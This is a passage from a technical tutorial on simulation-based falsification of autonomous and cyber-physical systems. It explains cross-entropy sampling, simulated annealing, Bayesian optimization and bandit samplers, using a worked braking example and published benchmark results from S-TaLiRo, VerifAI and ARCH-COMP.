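|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 0 | 0.06 | 30–44 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 9–13 | 0 | 0.06 | 44–58 | 0.25 | 0.235 |
| 13–17 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 58–72 | 0.25 | 0.235 |
| 17–21 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 72–86 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 21–25 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 86–100 | 0 | 0.06 |

The search now draws fast cars and close obstacles more often, even though none of the draws used to update it was a crash. The next draw has a 12.7% chance of producing a crash, up from 5.0%. That chance would rise to 71% if the bucket probabilities exactly matched the true shares of the failure region.

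However, the gain came too late for this problem, because the opening batch used 20 simulations and a random search needs only 20 on average to find its first crash. Adapting the distribution is useful when failures are so rare that a random search would run for many batches before finding one.

### Separate buckets in VerifAI

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler also divides each parameter's range into equal buckets and keeps a separate list of probabilities for each parameter. Scenic can call this sampler, and its documented source code uses five buckets when the user gives no starting distribution for a parameter. A discrete parameter gets one probability per value. To draw a point, the sampler picks a bucket for each parameter independently, then a random value inside that bucket.

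Unlike the textbook method, this sampler doesn't update on positive feedback, according to a comment in the code. Scenic relies on this when it rejects a scene for breaking one of the program's own constraints. It reports a score of 1 for that scene, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But near misses also have positive scores, so they don't change the probabilities either, and the sampler adapts only after a violation.

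Suppose the sampler draws the failing Halton point from the previous section, at 21.9 m/s and 30.9 m, and each violation moves 10% of each variable's probability to the bucket where it occurred. The probabilities of the top speed bucket and the nearest distance bucket then rise from 0.2 to 0.28, and those of all the other buckets fall to 0.18. The chance of another crash rises from 5.0% to 8.8%.

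A sampler that starts from a uniform distribution therefore finds its first counterexample no sooner than uniform random sampling does, but it finds later ones faster. An engineer can let the sampler learn from near misses by tightening the requirement. If the car must stay 5 m from the obstacle, the runs that stopped 2.8 m and 1.0 m short become violations.

In an experiment by Viswanadha and colleagues, a car had to stay at least 5 meters from each of five other cars at an intersection. They combined the five requirements so that a run counted as unsafe only if it broke all of them. The cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample. A run that broke four of the five still had a positive score, so the sampler may never have updated its probabilities.

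### When failures need a combination

Separate probabilities for each parameter are easy to learn, but they can't represent a dependence between parameters. For example, if two cars approach a crossing from equal distances, each either slow or fast, they arrive together, and may collide, only if both are slow or both are fast. Other conditions can make these collisions rare, as long as those conditions favor neither speed.

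Half of the collisions involve two slow cars and half involve two fast ones. The best-fitting probability of "slow" is therefore 0.5 for each car, the same value the sampler started with. Even after collecting thousands of collisions, the sampler can still pair a slow car with a fast one in half of its runs.

This flat state is also unstable if the search drops the weights q(x)/f(x; θ). Suppose the first few collisions happen to be mostly slow ones, and refitting to them raises the probability of "slow" to 0.6 for both cars. The sampler now draws two slow cars 36% of the time and two fast cars 16%, so slow pairs make up 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the next collisions. Refitting sets both probabilities to 0.69, and further rounds give 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. Almost every run now has a matching pair, but the sampler draws two fast cars only about twice in a million runs. In theory the weights would correct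 the imbalance, but they can't once the sampler has stopped drawing fast pairs to reweight.

The obvious remedy is to give each combination of buckets its own probability. With four cells, the sampler would learn to put half of its draws on two slow cars and half on two fast ones. But six parameters with five buckets each make 15,625 cells, compared with 30 probabilities when each parameter is sampled separately, and a budget of 1,500 simulations could visit less than a tenth of those cells. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, consider options ranging from a complete division into cells to distributions factored with a graphical model, which records which parameters depend on each other. Such a model could link the two speeds and treat the weather separately, but the engineer or another algorithm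 has to work out which links matter. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest analyzing how parameters vary together as future work for VerifAI.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing keeps only one current point instead of a distribution. It takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. In each step, the search proposes a new point, usually near the current one, simulates it and computes the change in score, Δ. If the score went down or stayed the same, the search moves to the new point. If it went up, the search still moves there with probability

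exp(−Δ/T)

where T is a positive number called the temperature. Otherwise it stays where it is and proposes another point.

A step that worsens the score by 1 has a 0.37 chance of acceptance at T = 1 and a 0.02 chance at T = 0.25. The standard method starts with a high temperature T so that the search can explore, then lowers T until it accepts almost only improvements.

The two-sided braking example shows why it can be worth accepting a worse score. From 10 m/s and 50 m, where the score is about 21, the route to the crashes leads over a ridge where the score is 30. The search would accept a step up to the ridge with probability 0.42 at T = 10 but only 0.0002 at T = 1. (A long jump can also land beyond the ridge without touching it, if the proposals reach that far.)

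Whether a temperature is high depends on the units of the score. If the engineers recorded the gap in feet instead of meters, a step that worsens it by one meter would raise the score by 3.28, and at T = 1 its chance of acceptance would fall from 0.37 to 0.04. The units don't affect the elite version of cross-entropy, because it uses only the order of the scores.

S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox for falsification, made this kind of search widely known in the field. As Abbas and colleagues describe it, S-TaLiRo's version adjusts β = 1/T from time to time, rather than cooling on a fixed schedule, so that it accepts about as many proposals as it rejects. It raises β when too many acceptances show that the search is drifting, and lowers β when a long series of rejections suggests that the search is stuck in a local minimum. ATheNA, a later tool, also uses simulated annealing, but it combines the robustness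 score with a score that engineers write by hand.

S-TaLiRo proposes points by a method called hit-and-run. It picks a random direction, calculates how far it can move either way without leaving the allowed ranges, and draws a step from that interval. The user can make short steps more likely. Drawing the new point from a normal distribution around the current one would be simpler, but many proposals near the edge of the parameter space would fall outside it. This matters in the braking example, where the failures are in a corner.

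If β stays fixed, the search should in theory end up visiting each point with a frequency proportional to exp(−βρ). Of two points whose scores differ by 1, it visits the lower-scoring one 2.7 times as often at β = 1 and 55 times as often at β = 4. These frequencies hold only in the long run, and Abbas and colleagues warn that the search may have to be very long to reach them. They give no guarantee that a search of practical length finds the lowest score.

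### Results against uniform sampling

Abbas and colleagues compared their method with uniform random sampling on two systems. One was the automatic transmission. The other was a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit used to convert signals between analog and digital form, whose three internal quantities must all stay between −1 and 1. Each search could use up to 1,000 simulations, and they ran 100 searches per method. The table gives the number of searches that found a violation:

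| Problem | Guided by the score | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, requirement 1 | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, requirement 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Transmission, requirement 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Transmission, requirement 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Transmission, requirement 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

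Requirement 3 is the clearest evidence that near misses can help. The random searches made 100,000 draws in total without a violation, so by the 3/n rule the failure region fills less than about 0.003% of the space. Half of the guided searches found a violation within 1,000 simulations. The modulator rows show a similar pattern within a single system. As a narrower input range makes violations rarer, the two methods go from practically equal to 21 against 1.

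On the easy requirements, random sampling was at least as good as guided search. It succeeded in every run on requirement 1 and took 3 seconds on average, compared with 11 for the guided method. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to guided searches getting trapped in local minima. They recommend random sampling early in a design, when errors are common, and guided search once the design has matured.

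They also state that the guided method reaches lower scores even when it finds no violation. Their results support this for the transmission but not for the modulator. On the modulator with the widest inputs, the unsuccessful guided searches stopped at an average score of 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the unsuccessful random searches. This would happen if the guided searches got trapped in local minima.

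Some requirements also concern discrete states, such as which gear the transmission is in, and an ordinary distance doesn't measure how far third gear is from first. Abbas and colleagues instead score each run with two numbers. The first is the number of mode changes that separate the run from a violation, and the second is a distance that matters only when the first numbers are equal. On the hardest navigation problem that either guided or random search solved, 47 of 100 searches guided by a simple form of this score succeeded, against 5 for random search. A form that also measures how close the system is to its next mode change succeeded in 38, so the extra detail brought no visible benefit.

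Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos compared cross-entropy sampling with the other search methods in S-TaLiRo on a set of benchmark systems and concluded that it found violations faster and more consistently. Both had also worked on S-TaLiRo's annealing-style search, so they had a stake in both methods. The two papers were written before neural networks were common in such benchmarks, and results on a transmission or a modulator give little indication of how the robustness score behaves when a network misreads a camera image.

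### Premature convergence

The main objection to these methods is that they concentrate on the worst runs found so far and stop looking elsewhere too early. Viswanadha and colleagues criticize most of VerifAI's older samplers for either only exploring or only exploiting what they have found.

A search that settles on one region before its first counterexample may spend the rest of its budget around a harmless local minimum. This appears to have happened to the guided transmission searches that failed where random sampling always succeeded. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler avoids this risk if it starts from a uniform distribution, because it doesn't settle until it has found a violation. After a counterexample, settling does harm only if the engineers want to find other kinds of failure. Fremont and colleagues relied on settling to generate failures for retraining TaxiNet.

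Smoothing delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. When the old distribution keeps 30% of the weight, a bucket that starts with probability 0.2 and never appears in the elite falls to 0.06, 0.018 and 0.005 in three rounds. When the old distribution keeps 90% after each violation, as in the VerifAI illustration, 20 violations in other buckets reduce the probability to 0.024, and 40 reduce it to 0.003. An engineer can prevent a complete collapse by reserving a fixed part of the budget, say one run in ten, for uniform draws. Those draws find other failures at a tenth of the speed of a purely random search.

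A broad starting distribution and a large first batch make it less likely that chance decides which region the search settles on. In the crossing example, the share of slow collisions is much more likely to reach 60% among 10 collisions than among 200. But a larger batch also means fewer rounds for the same budget. For simulated annealing, a high starting temperature and restarts from a new random point serve the same purpose. Abbas and colleagues suggest restarts but didn't use them in their comparison, and with them their method might have done better on the easy requirements. *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) combines annealing with gradient descent, which helps the search reach a minimum faster but doesn't by itself help it leave one.

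Users can also give the sampler a starting distribution, or prior, for a parameter. In Scenic, this could be a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3 for a car's position, which the sampler converts to buckets. Fremont and colleagues recommend this when engineers suspect where a failure lies. In the braking example, putting half of the draws in the top speed bucket and dividing the rest equally would raise the share of crashes from 5% to 11% before the sampler had learned anything. Putting half in the lowest speed bucket instead would cut it to 3%.

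A prior helps prevent premature convergence only if it is broad or gives weight to each of several separate faults that the engineers already suspect. A narrow prior makes the search converge even sooner, on the failure the engineers expected. The sampler never draws from a bucket with zero prior probability, so no violation there can raise that bucket's probability.

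## Search with a statistical model of the score: Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses the results of every earlier simulation to choose the next one. It fits a surrogate model, which predicts the scores of settings that nobody has simulated yet, and calculates from it which setting to try next. Simulated annealing keeps only one current point, and cross-entropy sampling keeps only a distribution fitted to its worst runs, so neither uses most of the information from their other runs. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) traces Bayesian optimization to papers that Kushner published in 1962 and 1964. Falsification tools have offered it since 2017.

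Bayesian optimization is most useful when simulations are slow. Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos (2021), in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*, point out that a single run can take minutes to hours. Spending ten seconds of computing to choose the next run well then adds little to the total time. They criticize annealing and cross-entropy for needing too many simulations, partly because these methods have many settings that are hard to tune. Methods that only search locally need fewer simulations but often get trapped in local optima. They argue that Bayesian optimization balances exploring with refining and reaches good solutions in relatively few runs.

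The search goes like this:

1. Simulate a small initial sample, for example a Latin hypercube.
2. Fit the surrogate model to all the scores so far.
3. Use the model to calculate how promising each unsimulated point is, and find the most promising one. This step needs no simulation.
4. Simulate that point, add its score to the data and return to step 2, until a run violates the requirement or the budget runs out.

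VerifAI hands steps 2 and 3 to GPyOpt, an open-source Python package for Bayesian optimization with Gaussian processes.

### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is the usual surrogate model. It treats the unknown score function as random and assumes that the scores at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. To specify one, an engineer needs a mean m, which is the guess for a point about which nothing is known, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the scores at two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

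k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²)

Here σ is the typical distance of the scores from m, and ℓⱼ is the length scale of parameter j. The scores at two points that differ by one length scale in a single parameter have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three, so a run gives almost no information about the score at points that far away. A parameter that hardly affects the score, such as the obstacle's color in the braking example, should get a very long length scale.

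Suppose the search has simulated n points and recorded their scores in a vector y. Let K be the n × n matrix of covariances between those points, and let **k** be the vector of their covariances with a new point x. The model's prediction for x is then a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ(x) = m + **k**ᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

s²(x) = σ² − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**

The mean starts at m and moves toward the scores of nearby runs. The matrix K⁻¹ keeps runs in almost the same place from counting as independent evidence. The variance starts at σ² and shrinks near simulated points, reaching zero at the points themselves if the simulator is deterministic.

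In the braking example with the distance fixed at 30 m, only the speed varies. Runs at 10 and 15 m/s scored 18.8 and 8.4. With m = 20, σ = 20 and a length scale of 5 m/s, the model predicts a score of 13.0 at 12.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The true score is 14.0. At 21 m/s, well above both tested speeds, it predicts 12.5 with a standard deviation of 16.7. The true score is −8.1, a crash. The prediction is poor, but the standard deviation is large enough that a crash is quite possible under the model.

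The length scale matters a great deal. At 2 m/s, the model's prediction for 21 m/s is 19.9 with a deviation of 20, which is the same as knowing nothing. At 10 m/s, it is 2.6 with a deviation of 7.4. Programs usually choose m, σ and the length scales by maximizing the likelihood of the observed scores:

log p(y) = −½(y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

The first term favors settings that fit the scores closely, and the second penalizes a model flexible enough to fit almost any scores. Two runs are far too few to determine the best settings, which is one reason to simulate an initial sample before relying on the model.

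### Choosing the next point

An acquisition function turns the model's mean and deviation into a single number that measures how useful a simulation at x would be. The best known is expected improvement. Let y* be the lowest score so far. If a run at x scores less than y*, the improvement is the difference, and otherwise it is zero. Averaging the improvement over the model's normal distribution for x gives

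EI(x) = (y* − μ)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (y* − μ)/s

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. A low mean or a large deviation raises the result.

Suppose the lowest score so far is 1.0 and there are two candidates. The model predicts a score of 2 with a standard deviation of 3 for the first, and 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the second. For the first, z = −1/3, so the expected improvement is −1 × 0.369 + 3 × 0.377, or about 0.76. The second has an expected improvement of only about 0.14, even though its mean is already below 1.0, because its score is unlikely to be much below 0.9. The search therefore simulates the first candidate. This is sensible for falsification, since under the model the first has a 25% chance of a negative score and the second has almost none.

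The lower confidence bound is a simpler rule. It picks the point with the smallest value of

LCB(x) = μ(x) − κs(x)

where κ is a number that the user sets. A large κ sends the search to places it knows little about, and κ = 0 sends it to the lowest predicted mean. Between the two candidates above, the uncertain one wins for any κ above 0.39.

Both rules can be applied to the braking model with its two runs:

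| Speed (m/s) | True score | Predicted mean | Deviation | Expected improvement | LCB, κ = 1 | LCB, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 14.8 | 1.2 | 8.4 | −6.4 |
| 12.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 21 | −8.1 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 4.8 | −4.2 | −20.9 |
| 25 | −21.6 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 4.1 | −1.9 | −21.7 |

Of these four speeds, expected improvement and the cautious bound select 21 m/s, while the bolder bound selects 25 m/s. Either speed gives a crash on the third simulation. A random draw would also have had a fair chance of finding a crash, because a third of the speed range leads to one at this distance. None of the rules selects 12.5 m/s, where the model's prediction is already fairly certain.

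### What each choice costs

Working with K⁻¹ takes the most time. Factoring an n × n matrix takes about n³/3 operations, so doubling the number of runs makes it take eight times as long. With 1,500 runs, it takes about 1.1 billion operations, or about a tenth of a second on a computer that does ten billion per second. If the program tries 100 combinations of length scales each time it chooses a run, choosing the last run takes about 11 seconds, and choosing all 1,500 takes about 70 minutes.

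The same simulations would take 25 hours at one minute each, so the modeling would add about 5% to the simulation time. Abbas and colleagues' automatic transmission model took about 93 seconds for 1,000 simulations. At that speed, the 70 minutes of modeling would be about 30 times the simulation time for the same number of runs, and a random search could use those minutes for tens of thousands more. Mathesen and colleagues accordingly recommend Bayesian optimization only when observations are slow to obtain.

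Programs can avoid much of this work by refitting the length scales only occasionally and updating the existing factorization in between, which takes operations proportional to n² instead of n³. The cubic growth still limits long searches. With 15,000 runs, one factorization would take nearly two minutes, and 100 would take about three hours.

A search can also save time by using faster, less accurate simulators for some runs. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) applies this to controllers trained by machine learning. The search chooses both the scenario parameters and a simulator, from a set that ranges from crude and fast to accurate and slow. If the simulators usually agree, a few fast runs can rule out large safe areas, and the search can keep the accurate simulator for points where a violation seems more likely. A violation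 in a crude simulator counts as a counterexample only if the accurate simulator confirms it.

### Separate models for the parts of a requirement

When a requirement has several parts joined by "and", its score is the lowest of the parts' scores. The combined score has a kink wherever a different part becomes the lowest, and a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel represents kinks poorly. Taking the minimum also discards the other parts' scores. In an example from Mathesen and colleagues, a vehicle must stay below 20 mph and its engine below 4,000 rpm. If a run peaks at 12 mph and 3,950 rpm, its partial scores are 8 and 50. The combined score is 8, which gives the search no information about the engine, even though the engine came within about 1% of its limit.

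Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, instead fit a separate Gaussian process to the score of each part of the requirement, so no model has to fit the kinks that "and" and "or" create in the overall score. The search can then combine the lower confidence bounds by the same rules that the temporal logic applies to the scores, taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". If each part's score lies above its own bound, the minimum of the scores lies above the minimum of the bounds, and the same holds for the maximum.

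Mathesen and colleagues propose minBO, which uses expected improvement for requirements joined by "and". It fits one Gaussian process per requirement to the same runs. For each model, it finds the point with the highest expected improvement over the lowest score any requirement has had so far. It then simulates the best of these points and updates all the models with the result. With three requirements, the modeling takes three times as long, but each step still needs only one simulation.

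The first tests of minBO used invented functions with a known minimum of 0. Each function returned the lowest value among three component functions at each point, and every search was repeated 50 times. In two dimensions, after 50 evaluations, minBO came within 0.4 of the minimum on average, and standard Bayesian optimization came within 6.3. In three dimensions, after 80 evaluations, the average gaps were 3.7 for minBO and 6.7 for standard Bayesian optimization.

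They then compared the two on a model of an automatic transmission and one of an F-16 fighter jet whose autopilot should pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Each system had three requirements, and each search could use 300 simulations:

| System | Method | Successful searches | Mean simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | minBO | 48 of 50 | 68.7 |
| Transmission | Standard | 49 of 50 | 65.8 |
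| F-16 | minBO | 50 of 50 | 16.3 |
| F-16 | Standard | 38 of 50 | 24.5 |

On the transmission, all three requirements concern speed, so their scores are on the same scale and separate models bring no benefit. On the F-16, one requirement concerns altitude and another concerns the roll and pitch angles. The angle scores are much smaller, so a single model fails to capture the altitude score.

The F-16 figures also suggest how the standard method fails. Of the 50 searches, 12 ran 300 simulations without finding a counterexample. This would almost never happen if every simulation had the same chance of success and a search needed about 25 on average. These 12 searches probably settled on the wrong part of the requirement early and never left it. Bayesian optimization can therefore converge prematurely, as critics say annealing does, even though its acquisition function rewards uncertainty.

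Separate models don't fully remove the problem of scale, because minBO compares expected improvements, which still depend on the units. Suppose the lowest score so far is 8, the speed model predicts 8 with a standard deviation of 4, and the engine model predicts 1,500 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The expected improvement is 1.6 for the speed and 30 for the engine, so minBO would favor the engine, though the speed is far more likely to set a new record. This could delay the search when the requirement that is easiest to violate has the smaller numbers. Comparing the probabilities of a violation instead would avoid this delay, since they don't depend on units.

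Mathesen and colleagues compared minBO only with standard Bayesian optimization and left other comparisons to future work. Their results show that separate models help when scales differ, but they don't show that either method needs fewer simulations than random sampling or annealing.

### Conjunctive Bayesian optimization

Engineers often have a list of requirements for one system and want a counterexample to each. One simulation can provide scores for the whole list, so the requirements don't need separate searches. Chotaliya, Khandait and Pedrielli (2026) developed conjunctive Bayesian optimization, which joins the requirements with "and" and searches for a violation of the combination. Once it finds a violation of one requirement, it drops that requirement and continues with the rest.

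minBO models each requirement independently, whereas the conjunctive method also models how the scores of different requirements depend on each other. This could help with three requirements on the transmission that all apply when the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. The car must then stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds, below 50 for the first 8 and below 65 for the first 20. A run that gains speed unusually quickly is likely to have low scores on all three, so a result for one says something about the others. When there is only one requirement, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian optimization.

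ConBO-LS, a version for long lists of requirements, was entered in ARCH-COMP as part of Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python successor to S-TaLiRo. According to the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), it also concentrates on the requirements that look most likely to fail. It starts with 100 sampled points and then chooses the others one at a time. It is limited to 1,500 simulations for all of a system's requirements together, whereas other tools can run 1,500 for each. On the transmission, which has ten requirements, ConBO-LS therefore has a tenth of the simulations available to other tools.

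The published results don't show a clear advantage over uniform random sampling. For three requirements on the transmission and one on a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet, they are as follows:

| Requirement | ConBO-LS: successes, mean simulations | Uniform random: successes, mean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Second gear, once engaged, must hold (AT52) | 10 of 10, 6.3 | 10 of 10, 4.1 |
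| Fourth gear, once engaged, must hold (AT54) | 6 of 10, 1,008 | 3 of 10, 932 |
| Speed limit over 8 seconds (AT6b) | 9 of 10, 545 | 10 of 10, 251 |
| Magnet must settle (NN) | 10 of 10, 367 | 10 of 10, 39 |

The first row does not test the surrogate model, which starts choosing points only after the first 100. The ten searches averaged 6.3 simulations, or 63 in total, so each found its counterexample before then. The result for fourth gear favors ConBO-LS, but with ten searches each, six successes against three could easily be chance.

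In the last row, at least half of ConBO-LS's searches needed 236 simulations or more, which is odd. At the rate random sampling achieved, 100 random points should find a violation 93% of the time, so ConBO-LS should usually have succeeded within its initial sample. The rules for these results let each tool define its own input signals, and the two tools probably searched different spaces. If so, the row is weak evidence about how well Bayesian optimization works.

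Sharing one budget across requirements is only a partial defense of ConBO-LS. ConBO-LS needs fewer runs than tools that start a new search for every requirement, but a random search could save just as many by scoring each run against all the requirements.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of kernel

Separate models remove the kinks caused by the requirement, but the system itself can still cause jumps in the score. In the dusk version of the braking example, the score at 20 m/s and 50 m jumps from 15 down to −5. Suppose this happens at 18:30 and a run at 18:00 has scored 15. With m = 15, σ = 10 and a length scale of four hours, the model predicts a score of 15 at 19:00, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The true score is eight standard deviations lower. If the best score so far is 1, the expected improvement at 19:00 is practically zero, so it gives no reason to run a simulation at that time.

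The search may still find the failure by trying a later time. At midnight, six hours from the nearest run, the deviation is 9.5 and the expected improvement is about 0.3, so the search will try midnight once better options run out. That run is a counterexample if the network is slow all night. But if the network is slow only for an hour around sunset, the model can wrongly rule out that hour based on afternoon runs, which uniform sampling would not do.

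*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the true function may be less smooth than the Gaussian process assumes, which can hinder the search. Fitting the length scales to the data only partly helps. If two neighboring runs have very different scores, the likelihood favors a short length scale, and the kernel applies it to the whole space. The model then predicts badly even where the score is smooth, and the search behaves almost like random sampling but takes more computation. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* similarly argues that a single Gaussian process either smooths over sharp transitions or adds spurious noise in smooth regions.

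Its remedy is to let the search divide the data into regimes and fit a Gaussian process with its own length scales to each. In the dusk example, one model would cover the day and another the night. The method can't predict a regime that the search hasn't yet simulated. Part-X, another method in Ψ-TaLiRo, also fits local models to parts of the space and requires the score to be continuous only locally. Kim and colleagues keep a single Gaussian process but correct its uncertainty estimates by comparing earlier predictions with the results. After a few large prediction errors, the estimated uncertainty increases for areas the search hasn't visited.

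A less smooth kernel is an easier precaution. The Matérn 5/2 kernel replaces the exponential above with

(1 + √5r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5r)

where r is the distance between the two points in length scales. Its functions have two derivatives, whereas those of the squared exponential have infinitely many, so it adapts better to sharp bends. It still assumes continuity and offers no protection against a true jump.

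How well a Gaussian process can model the score depends on the learned system. It can follow the score if a network's distance error grows gradually as the light fades, but not if the network suddenly fails to see a pedestrian. minBO's good results come from a transmission and an autopilot without a camera-based network, so they can't show which case is more common.

### The lowest score or any violation

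Expected improvement was designed for finding a minimum, but a falsification search can stop at any score below zero, and the two aims can favor different candidates. Suppose again that the best score so far is 1.0. The model predicts a score of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one candidate, and 5 with a standard deviation of 10 for another. The first has an 84% chance of being a counterexample and the second only 31%. But expected improvement is higher for the second, at 2.3 against 1.5, because a run there could score −10 or −15.

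The natural alternative is to choose the point with the highest probability of a negative score, Φ(−μ/s). This rule picks the first candidate. In the braking table it picks 21 m/s, as expected improvement does, with a probability of 23%. However, it relies more heavily on the model. If the stated deviation of 0.5 is far too small, the search can use many runs on points that look like near-certain failures but narrowly pass.

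Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, found that the choice of acquisition function affects how many simulations the search needs on some benchmark problems. An engineer who doesn't know whether a problem is one of these could alternate between the two rules. If each rule kept its own data, the search would need at most twice as many runs as the better rule would alone.

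A bare violation may not be enough, because a run that scores −0.01 may pass after a tiny change to the speed or a small correction to the simulator. Expected improvement favors deep violations, which are usually more stable, but a deep violation can still be an isolated point. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead searches for the setting that keeps meeting a fixed threshold under the largest possible shift in its inputs. The paper is about design, where meeting the threshold is desirable, but with the sign reversed the same search would look for a counterexample in the middle of a failure region. This takes more simulations than stopping at the first negative score, so it makes sense mainly when engineers doubt that their simulator is accurate enough to trust a narrow failure.

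## Dividing the budget between new and known regions: bandits, tree search and restarts

A search that only exploits what it has learned keeps finding the same failure. If ten runs in the braking example have crashed at high speed and short distance, an eleventh crash from that region adds little. A search that only explores doesn't use what it has learned, so after those ten crashes a Halton sampler still makes about 95% of its runs where the car stops in time.

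Engineers could fix the division in advance, for instance by reserving one run in ten for uniform draws, but that share would stay the same however many times the search had tried each region. Bandit methods can instead recompute the division before every run from the results so far. Bayesian optimization does this too, using the uncertainty of its surrogate model. A simple bandit method needs only the number of runs and failures in each region, so it doesn't have to assume that the score varies smoothly.

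### The upper confidence bound

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from slot machines. Each arm pays out with its own fixed but unknown probability, and the player wants as many payouts as possible from a limited number of pulls. In falsification, an arm is a region of the parameter space, a pull is a simulation and a payout is a counterexample.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule gives each arm j a score and pulls the arm with the highest one:

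Qⱼ = μⱼ + √(2 ln t / nⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the share of the arm's runs that failed, nⱼ is the number of those runs, and t is the total number of runs on all arms. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the arm collects runs and grows slowly while other arms are run, so the search eventually returns to every arm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an arm's true failure rate exceeds Q after a given number of runs is at most 1/t⁴, so Q is an optimistic estimate of that rate.

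Suppose the search has done 100 runs. A region with 10 failures in 40 runs scores 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. A region with no failures in 5 runs scores 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the search samples there next. If every run in the second region passes, it gets about 13 more runs before its score falls below that of the first region.

Regret is the average number of payouts lost by not pulling the best arm every time. Under UCB, it grows only in proportion to ln t. Suppose an arm's failure rate is Δ below the best arm's. After 8 ln t / Δ² pulls, its bonus has fallen to Δ/2, and from then on it can outscore the best arm only if one of the two observed failure shares is far from its true rate, which is rare. This guarantee is weak at ordinary budgets. With 1,500 runs and Δ = 0.2, the formula gives about 1,460 pulls, nearly the whole budget, although the rule usually does much better.

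### VerifAI's bandit sampler

Viswanadha and colleagues built their bandit sampler on VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler and kept its buckets, N for each parameter, which now serve as arms:

1. Visit every bucket once, so that no visit count is zero.
2. For each parameter separately, compute Q for all its buckets and pick the highest, breaking ties at random.
3. Draw a random value inside each chosen bucket and run the simulation.
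4. Add one visit to each chosen bucket and, if the run violated the requirement, one failure. Return to step 2.

When there are several requirements in order of priority, the sampler counts only the most serious combinations of violations found so far.

The published description contradicts itself in two places. Viswanadha and colleagues write that the sampler picks the bucket that minimizes Q, but their algorithm takes the maximum. The maximum must be right, because a sampler that minimized Q would avoid buckets with many failures or few visits. They also define μ as the proportion of counterexamples in a bucket, but their first sampling step adds up the counterexamples without dividing by the number of visits. In the example above, the region with 10 failures would then score 10.48, and the other region's bonus couldn't grow enough to match that within any realistic budget.

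Until the first counterexample, every μ is zero, so a bucket with the fewest visits always has the highest score. Each round of N runs then uses every bucket of every parameter exactly once and pairs them at random, so the round is a small Latin hypercube sample. Like VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, the bandit sampler is effectively passive until the first failure. In the braking example, with five buckets per parameter, a round of five runs finds a crash 25% of the time, compared with 22% for five independent draws.

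### Choosing each parameter separately

The regret guarantee assumes that each arm has a fixed failure rate. That holds if only one parameter varies, or if the sampler draws the others from a fixed distribution. It doesn't hold when several bandits run at once, because the failure rate of one parameter's bucket then depends on the values the other bandits select. In the braking example, speeds of 21–25 m/s lead to a crash in 90% of runs at distances of 30–44 m, 14% at 44–58 m and none at longer distances. The observed crash rate for this top speed bucket therefore depends on which distances were sampled with it.

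The growing bonus still ensures that the sampler returns to every bucket of every parameter, but not to every combination of buckets. Each run's result counts for all the parameters. If they all have N buckets, as in the published algorithm, it follows from the steps above that the sampler only combines buckets with identical records of visits and failures. After the initial visits, each bucket of one parameter has a counterpart with the same record in every other parameter. The highest-scoring buckets are therefore counterparts, and the next run changes their records in the same way.

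Suppose the first crash comes from the top speed bucket and the nearest distance bucket. The sampler tries this pair again and mostly gets crashes, as the engineers want. When it next explores, it leaves both buckets at once. Pairs that contain neither bucket never crash, so no other bucket records a failure, and the sampler never again combines the top speed with another distance. It misses the 27% of the failure region outside this pair. If the first crash comes from 44–58 m instead, the sampler keeps pairing the top speed with a distance where only 14% of runs crash. It can then try the top speed at 30–44 m only if the two distance buckets happen to end up with the same record.

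Treating every combination of buckets as one arm would restore the guarantee, but with six parameters the initial visits would take many times the budget. A more practical remedy is to make each parameter's choice partly random, so that their records come to differ. Even without this change, Viswanadha and colleagues found more varied counterexamples in CARLA with the bandit sampler than with cross-entropy, though slightly fewer of them.

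### Tree search over input signals

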